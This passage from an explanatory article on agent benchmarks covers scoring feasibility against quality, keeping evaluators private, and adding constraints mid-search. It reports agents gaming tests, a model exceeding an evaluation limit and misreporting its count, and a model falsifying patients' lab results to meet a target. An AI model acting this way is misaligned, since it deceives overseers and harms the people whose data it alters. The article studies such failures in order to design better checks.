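Such a limit catches only impossible scores, so a false score of 2.65 would still pass. A test that no honest candidate can pass may expose subtler cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found stored copies of the expected answers and repeated them. Their cheating was exposed when they passed a faulty test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

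New checks can be wrong too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), LLMs wrote tests to block known exploits in programming tasks, but 61.9% of these tests rejected the reference solution. An LLM judge also classified 61 tests as blocking an exploit while accepting the reference solution, but running them showed that 30 of these classifications were wrong. A user should therefore try a new check on a candidate known to be good and on the bad candidate that passed the earlier checks.

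### Keeping the evaluator private

An agent that can read the evaluator's code can find which requirements the code doesn't check. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, keep this code private in their system, EvoTrias. EvoTrias gives the agent the objective, the constraints and the meaning of the metrics. After each submission, it returns whether the candidate was valid, its score and some summary measurements. The prompt forbids reading the evaluator's code, and software blocks attempts to do so.

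One of their tasks was to write a filter that removes noise from signals. The evaluator used five fixed test signals, although the user wanted a filter that works on signals in general. Ai and colleagues ran EvoTrias and two versions of another system, CORAL, with the evaluator either private or exposed. They then tested the final programs on new signals of the same kinds, and on others with different shapes and noise. These are the average scores across the three systems:

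| Evaluator | Original signals | New signals, same kinds | New signals, different kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Private | 0.702 | 0.698 | 0.704 |

Exposing the evaluator raised the original score by 0.093, but the advantage shrank to 0.052 on similar signals and 0.009 on different ones. One program from an exposed run detected which of the five kinds of signal it had received and applied settings tuned for that kind. The original score predicted performance on new signals much better when the evaluator was private.

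On the different kinds of signal, CORAL with one agent still gained 0.066 from seeing the evaluator, while CORAL with four agents and EvoTrias each lost 0.020. With only three runs per setting, losses that small could be due to chance. The prompts in the exposed runs also encouraged agents to read the evaluator, so access alone might have a smaller effect. On circle packing, exposure changed the score by less than 1%, because the task has no cases beyond the one tested.

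A private evaluator makes it harder to tailor a candidate to the tests, but it doesn't add missing checks, so the KV cache policies would still have passed.

### What a failure trace gives away

A failure trace also reveals part of the evaluator. A trace such as "Error rate 12%, limit 10%" helps an agent repair a controller and reveals only a limit that the prompt already states. A trace with the test inputs and expected outputs can help more, but the agent could then write code that works only on those inputs. Over many failures, an agent might also notice that the traces never mention some requirement in the prompt.

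*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification and told agents to follow the specification, so any solution that passed the tests counted as cheating. When agents could submit several times and see which tests had failed, their average success on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the changed ones rose from 33% to 38%.

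The increase in cheating occurred on tasks with no honest solution, so it probably overstates the risk on ordinary tasks. But a user can create an impossible task by accident, for example by setting an error limit that no controller can meet.

Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored their performance and stopped them from altering the tests, though some could still write code that treated the test cases specially.

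Another option was to let the agent stop and report that the task was faulty. This reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These results favour failure traces that report which stated constraint a candidate broke and by how much, but keep the evaluator's code and at least some of its test cases private.

### Rules that only the prompt states

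If no code checks a requirement, the user depends on the agent to follow the prompt. *VeRO* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make another agent better at answering science questions. The prompt barred Claude from looking at individual test questions and limited it to eight evaluations on the training questions, but no software enforced either rule.

GPT-5.4 reviewed the run afterwards and flagged ten violations. Four were for displaying test questions with their answers, which the agent first did while checking the data format. The other six all concerned a single breach of the limit on evaluations. The agent counted nine evaluations, argued that this was within the limit if one of them counted as shared, and repeated the total in later messages. The total of ten therefore overstates the number of separate violations, and it comes from only one run. Even so, a simple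 counter in the software would have prevented the ninth evaluation.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated workplaces. Each prompt set a performance target and stated legal, ethical or safety rules. Some checks had deliberate gaps. In one scenario, an agent had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. The eligibility check read patient files that the agent could edit, and one model changed the laboratory results of the other 25 patients so that they passed.

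A panel of LLM judges found intentional violations at rates ranging from 0% of runs for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Nine of the 12 models had rates of 25% or more. The researchers designed the scenarios to put the target and the rules in conflict, so these rates are not estimates of how often agents break rules in ordinary work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises against pooling rates of such behaviour from different experiments.

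Stricter prompts can reduce cheating. In one set of Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, GPT-5 and o3 each cheated more than 85% of the time with loosely worded prompts. When the prompt told them to stop and explain any faulty test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Because the effect varied so much between the two models, the evaluator should still check any requirement that can be measured.

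### Adding a constraint during a search

A user who discovers a missing check will want to add it, even halfway through a run. The new check shrinks the enforced feasible set, so some earlier winners may become infeasible and the best score may fall. If it does, the user loses nothing, because the old score came from a candidate they couldn't use.

The system must apply the new constraint to stored candidates as well as new ones. Otherwise, an old winner that violates it stays at the top and keeps being selected as a parent. If the evaluator saved the relevant measurement, the system can rank the candidates again. If not, it has to re-evaluate them, which can be slow for a large store.

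If the new check doesn't alter the primary metric, the user can find the new winner more quickly by testing the stored candidates in rank order and stopping at the first that passes. Each remaining candidate needs testing only before it is used as a parent. The user also has to add the new constraint to the prompt and correct any notes that recommend the old winner's approach.

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes a search that re-ranks its whole archive whenever the criteria change. Its LLM agents wrote programs for solving logic puzzles and new formulas for judging those programs. The system combined the formulas into one ranking, giving more weight to newer formulas and to those that agreed with the rest. By the end, it had 414 programs and 42 formulas.

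One program shows why the criteria needed to change. The first formula, written by an expert, estimated performance on large puzzles from results on smaller ones. It ranked this program second, although the evaluator had tested the program only on puzzles with up to 320 variables. The combined ranking, which also rewarded measured performance on large puzzles, put it 172nd. The top program in the combined ranking had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables, but the expert's formula had ranked it sixth.

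Changing the criteria didn't always improve the result. A separate run that kept the expert's formula throughout found the fastest program on puzzles with 2,560 variables, which needed about 497,000 steps, compared with 655,000 for the best program from the combined ranking. But a second run with the same fixed formula reached only 640 variables. The formulas were objectives rather than hard constraints, so the experiment supports re-ranking old candidates but doesn't show how a search recovers when a new constraint rules out its best parents.

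Recovery could be difficult if most of the population descends from an invalid winner. The user can try to repair those candidates, as Poudel and colleagues did by restoring the missing step, but little may remain afterwards, as their corrected scores of 68.2 and 27.0 show. Restarting from the best candidate that passes the new check may take less work, if the system kept one from before the fault spread.

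## Combining feasibility and quality in benchmark scores

On a single task, the success flag removes failed candidates from the ranking, so the evaluator does not need to score them. A benchmark that compares agents over many tasks has to assign failures a score, because every agent fails some tasks and an infeasible result has no valid objective value to count towards the agent's overall score.

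Suppose agent A returns a feasible solution on 50% of tasks, with an average quality of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Agent B returns one on 90% of tasks, with an average quality of 0.6. Averaging over only the feasible solutions puts A ahead, by 0.9 to 0.6. Counting every failure as zero puts B ahead, by 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) to 0.45 (0.5 × 0.9).

### Why the two averages disagree

The average over feasible solutions compares agents on different tasks. Suppose a benchmark has five easy tasks and five hard ones. Agent A solves only the easy ones, each with a quality of 0.9. Agent B solves the easy ones equally well and also solves four hard ones, each with a quality of 0.225. B's average is 0.6, lower than A's 0.9, although B matches A on every task A solved and solves four more.

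This is a *selection effect*. An agent's failures determine which tasks count towards its average, so failing a hard task removes a low score. It could even raise its average by submitting nothing whenever a task looks difficult.

Counting failures as zero removes that incentive, but zero is only one possible value. If a failure is worth v, A scores 0.45 + 0.5v and B scores 0.54 + 0.1v, so B scores higher only if v is below 0.225. A company that can fall back on last week's delivery schedule loses little when an agent fails, and might set v above 0.225. If nobody would notice that a schedule was infeasible until the lorries were on the road, v should probably be negative.

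The effect of a zero also depends on where the quality scale starts. Suppose a simple baseline method has a quality of 0.5, and the benchmark rescales quality so that this method scores zero. A's average of 0.9 becomes 0.8, and B's 0.6 becomes 0.2. With failures still counted as zero, A now wins by 0.40 to 0.18, because a failure scores the same as the baseline.

For a metric that the agent has to minimise, zero could be an excellent score. Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, faced this problem when they used LLMs to write search procedures for designing gravitational-wave detectors. They define a procedure's result on one detector layout as

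J = the lowest loss among the feasible designs it finds within its budget, or +∞ if it finds none.

Scoring a failure as infinity is fine for ranking procedures on one layout. But in an average over several layouts, a single failure makes the result infinite, however good the other scores are.

ADAPT therefore uses a score from 0 to 1 to guide the part of its search that looks for a good way to choose a starting design. Final quality makes up 60% of the score, and speed, improvement and consistency make up the rest. A program scores zero for a layout if it crashes, runs out of time or returns no usable starting design. Under the prompt's rules, failed and infeasible cases must also be included in the average.

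Feng and colleagues report their final results as plain losses. The mean was 0.204 on eight new layouts, compared with 0.452 for the best conventional optimiser. Every method they compared had a finite loss on all eight, so they didn't have to choose a value for failures there.

### A gate followed by a quality threshold

*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on 107 planning problems from areas such as manufacturing, transport and healthcare. The agent gets a written brief and data files, and has 45 minutes to write a program that produces a plan. A hidden validator then checks the plan, and a plan that breaks a hard constraint or the required format gets no credit.

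For a feasible plan, the validator usually compares the objective with two fixed points: a reference solution, and a bound that no plan can beat. The quality is

q = ½ × (1 + g/W), limited to the range from 0 to 1,

where g is the plan's improvement over the reference and W is the distance from the reference to the bound. An agent passes a task if its plan is feasible and q is above 0.4.

Suppose the reference plan costs €110,000 and the bound is €100,000, so W is €10,000. A plan that matches the reference has a quality q of 0.5, and one that reaches the bound has a q of 1. Any feasible plan that costs less than €112,000 passes. A plan that costs €120,000 or more has a q of 0, the same as an infeasible plan.

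For each run, ORAgentBench also stores a reward that separates those two cases. The reward is (1 + 2q)/3 for a feasible plan and zero for an infeasible one, so even the worst feasible plan gets a third of the maximum.

Benchmarks for fast code can use the same kind of rule. KernelBench, which asks language models to write GPU kernels, has a measure called fast_p. It is the share of tasks on which the kernel is correct and runs more than p times as fast as a reference program:

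fast_p = (tasks with a correct kernel and a speedup above p) / (all tasks).

With p = 0, this score is the share of correct kernels, and with p = 1 it is the share that are both correct and faster than the reference. Counting tasks also avoids a problem with averaging speedups. Ratios are usually averaged with the geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so one wrong kernel with a speedup of zero would make the average zero.

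The choice of p can change which agent wins. If one agent writes correct kernels on 90% of tasks but beats the reference on only 40%, and another is correct on 50% and beats the reference on all of those, the first leads on fast_0 and the second on fast_1. A single threshold also gives no extra credit for clearing it by a wide margin, so Li and colleagues plot pass rates at a range of quality thresholds. Several agents have similar pass rates around 0.4 but differ at stricter thresholds, because some of them mostly produce plans that barely pass.

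### Partial credit for infeasible results

Some benchmarks give an infeasible result part of the score. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, present Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, a set of 85 engineering tasks such as sizing cables or choosing cooling equipment. Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks themselves and developed the other 41 with AI agents. Most of those 41 use the formula

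s = 0.4p + 0.6 × G × O′.

Here p is the share of all constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. O′ is the design's quality. When the goal is the cheapest design, O′ is typically 0 for a compliant but unoptimised design and 1 for a design that costs no more than a proven lower bound.

Consider a task with 20 constraints:

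| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Meets every constraint, quality 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Meets every constraint, not optimised | 0.40 |
| Breaks one hard constraint, very cheap | 0.38 |
| Breaks two soft constraints, not optimised | 0.36 |

The gate gives the unsafe design in the third row no points for its low cost. But that design still ranks above the safe one in the last row, whose only faults might be in its documentation. Partial credit can therefore rank an infeasible design above a feasible one.

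It also makes the overall score hard to interpret. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, scored 50.6% on the whole benchmark and 48.0% on the 41 co-written tasks. On those tasks, its designs met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% met every hard one. Meeting 91% of the constraints is worth about 36 points, so roughly three quarters of the 48.0% came from partial credit and only a quarter from the quality of compliant designs. (This is approximate, because four of the tasks have scoring rules of their own. Two of those give an infeasible design up to 50%, and the other two give zero for a serious clash between pipes, cables and other equipment.)

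Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, give partial credit without this problem. Their benchmark, ERP-Bench, has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders and stock. The score out of 100 is

R = 0.25c if the result breaks any constraint, and
R = 25 + 0.60o + 0.15h if it meets them all,

where c is the percentage of constraint checks passed, o is a score for optimality and h is a score for record-keeping. An infeasible result always gets less than 25 and a feasible one at least 25. As with Deb's feasibility rules, failures have an order among themselves but stay below every success. An agent also gets zero on some tasks if it changes nothing, because an untouched database could otherwise earn points.

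On some tasks, the optimality score o combines a main objective with spending in lexicographic order. If the result achieves the best possible value of the main objective, o is 90 plus a tenth of the spending score. Otherwise, o is 90% of the score for the main objective, and spending doesn't count.

Suppose the main objective is to use as few suppliers as possible, and the best plan needs two. Assuming perfect records, a plan with three suppliers gets about 37 for the main objective, so o is about 33 and the total is about 60. A plan with two suppliers that spends twice as much as necessary gets about 94. This ranking is right only if the company would pay almost anything to use one fewer supplier.

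### Passing every check or none

Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, don't score quality separately at all. Their 150 scenarios ask an agent to do structural engineering work, such as building a computer model of a steel frame and calculating how it responds to loads. The benchmark turns accuracy into more pass/fail checks. If z_1 to z_k are the results of the k checks for a scenario, each either 1 or 0, the score for an attempt is

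z_1 × z_2 × … × z_k,

which is 1 only if every check passes. An agent's overall score is the average over all attempts.

Requiring an agent to pass every check suits work in which one mistake invalidates the later steps. A well-written report is useless if the calculation behind it used the wrong model. In one test, agents given only general modelling instructions passed the check for producing a model in 87.0% of attempts, but passed every benchmark check in only 22.0%. With StructureClaw's full set of specialised instructions and checks, they passed every benchmark check in 82.9%. A benchmark that checked only whether a model existed would have missed most of this difference.

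The drawback is that each extra check tends to lower the score, just as each extra constraint tends to lower the feasible share. Splitting one requirement into several checks can therefore lower every agent's score, even though their work is no worse.

A subset of the checks can also rank systems differently from the full set. When the input was an image or a technical drawing, GPT-5.5 was the best of six systems at recognising the type of structure (97.9%) but came fourth on passing every check (63.3%). Gemini 3.5 Flash recognised the type in 89.4% of cases and came first on passing every check (76.7%).

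### Feasibility and quality with different leaders

ORAgentBench has a close real-life counterpart to agents A and B. On its 32 easy tasks, three different systems lead, depending on the measure:

| System | Feasible plans | Average quality, failures as zero | Average quality of feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.78 |

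The last column is the combined quality divided by the feasible share, which assumes that every infeasible plan counted as zero. GPT-5.4 found the most feasible plans, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest combined quality, and MiniMax-M2.7 had the best feasible plans of all 14 systems. Yet on the full set of 107 tasks, MiniMax-M2.7 had the lowest pass rate, at 14.0%, and GPT-5.4 had the highest, at 35.5%.

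Small gaps in these results are unreliable. GPT-5.4 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the full benchmark by 38 passes to 37, with one run each. When Li and colleagues ran another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, three times, its pass rate on easy tasks had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points.

The selection effect can also distort a comparison between two versions of the same agent. On the 34 hard tasks, giving GPT-5.4 four general guides to optimisation raised its share of feasible plans from 24% to 32%. Its combined quality barely changed, from 0.20 to 0.21, so the average quality of its feasible plans fell from about 0.83 to 0.66. The agent may simply have found mediocre plans for about three tasks it would otherwise have failed, so the lower average doesn't mean the guides did harm. With one run per version, the differences could also be chance.

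In ERP-Bench, the gap between the two averages is much larger. Agents met every constraint in only 25.9% of attempts. The average optimality score was 93.4 out of 100 for feasible results, but about 24 with failures counted as zero, so the first average alone would overstate how close agents are to solving the benchmark.

A developer can also use the two figures together to decide what to improve. In ERP-Bench, agents that follow all the rules usually make near-optimal decisions, so a developer should work on getting agents to follow the rules. In ORAgentBench, many feasible plans still miss the quality threshold, so a developer has to work on both feasibility and quality.

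### Several attempts at each task

Benchmarks also have to combine the results of repeated attempts at the same task. ERP-Bench reports the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in five attempts. Qin and colleagues reject this kind of measure because it rewards retrying. They report the average success of a single attempt and the share of scenarios that an agent solves in all three of three attempts.

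How a benchmark combines results from repeated runs can matter more than which model is tested. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 13.7% of ORAgentBench's hard tasks in an average run, 32.4% at least once in three runs, and 2.9% in all three.

The best result over several attempts is the relevant figure for users who have a reliable success flag, because they can run the agent repeatedly and keep the best feasible solution, losing only time and money on failed attempts. Users without a flag can't tell which attempts succeeded, so the success rate of a single attempt is a better guide for them.

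### What to publish

A benchmark should publish at least three figures for each agent: the feasible share, the average quality of feasible results, and a combined score with the value it gives to a failure. For agents A and B, these would be 50%, 0.9 and 0.45, and 90%, 0.6 and 0.54. A reader who values failures differently can then calculate another combined score as

feasible share × quality + (1 − feasible share) × v.

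With results for each task, readers can also compare the agents on the tasks that both solved. In the ten-task example, A and B both have a quality of 0.9 on those tasks, which removes A's false advantage. This comparison ignores B's four extra solutions, so the feasible share is still needed.

The benchmark's designers should choose the score a failure receives before they see any results, because anyone who knows the figures for A and B can pick a score that makes either of them win.
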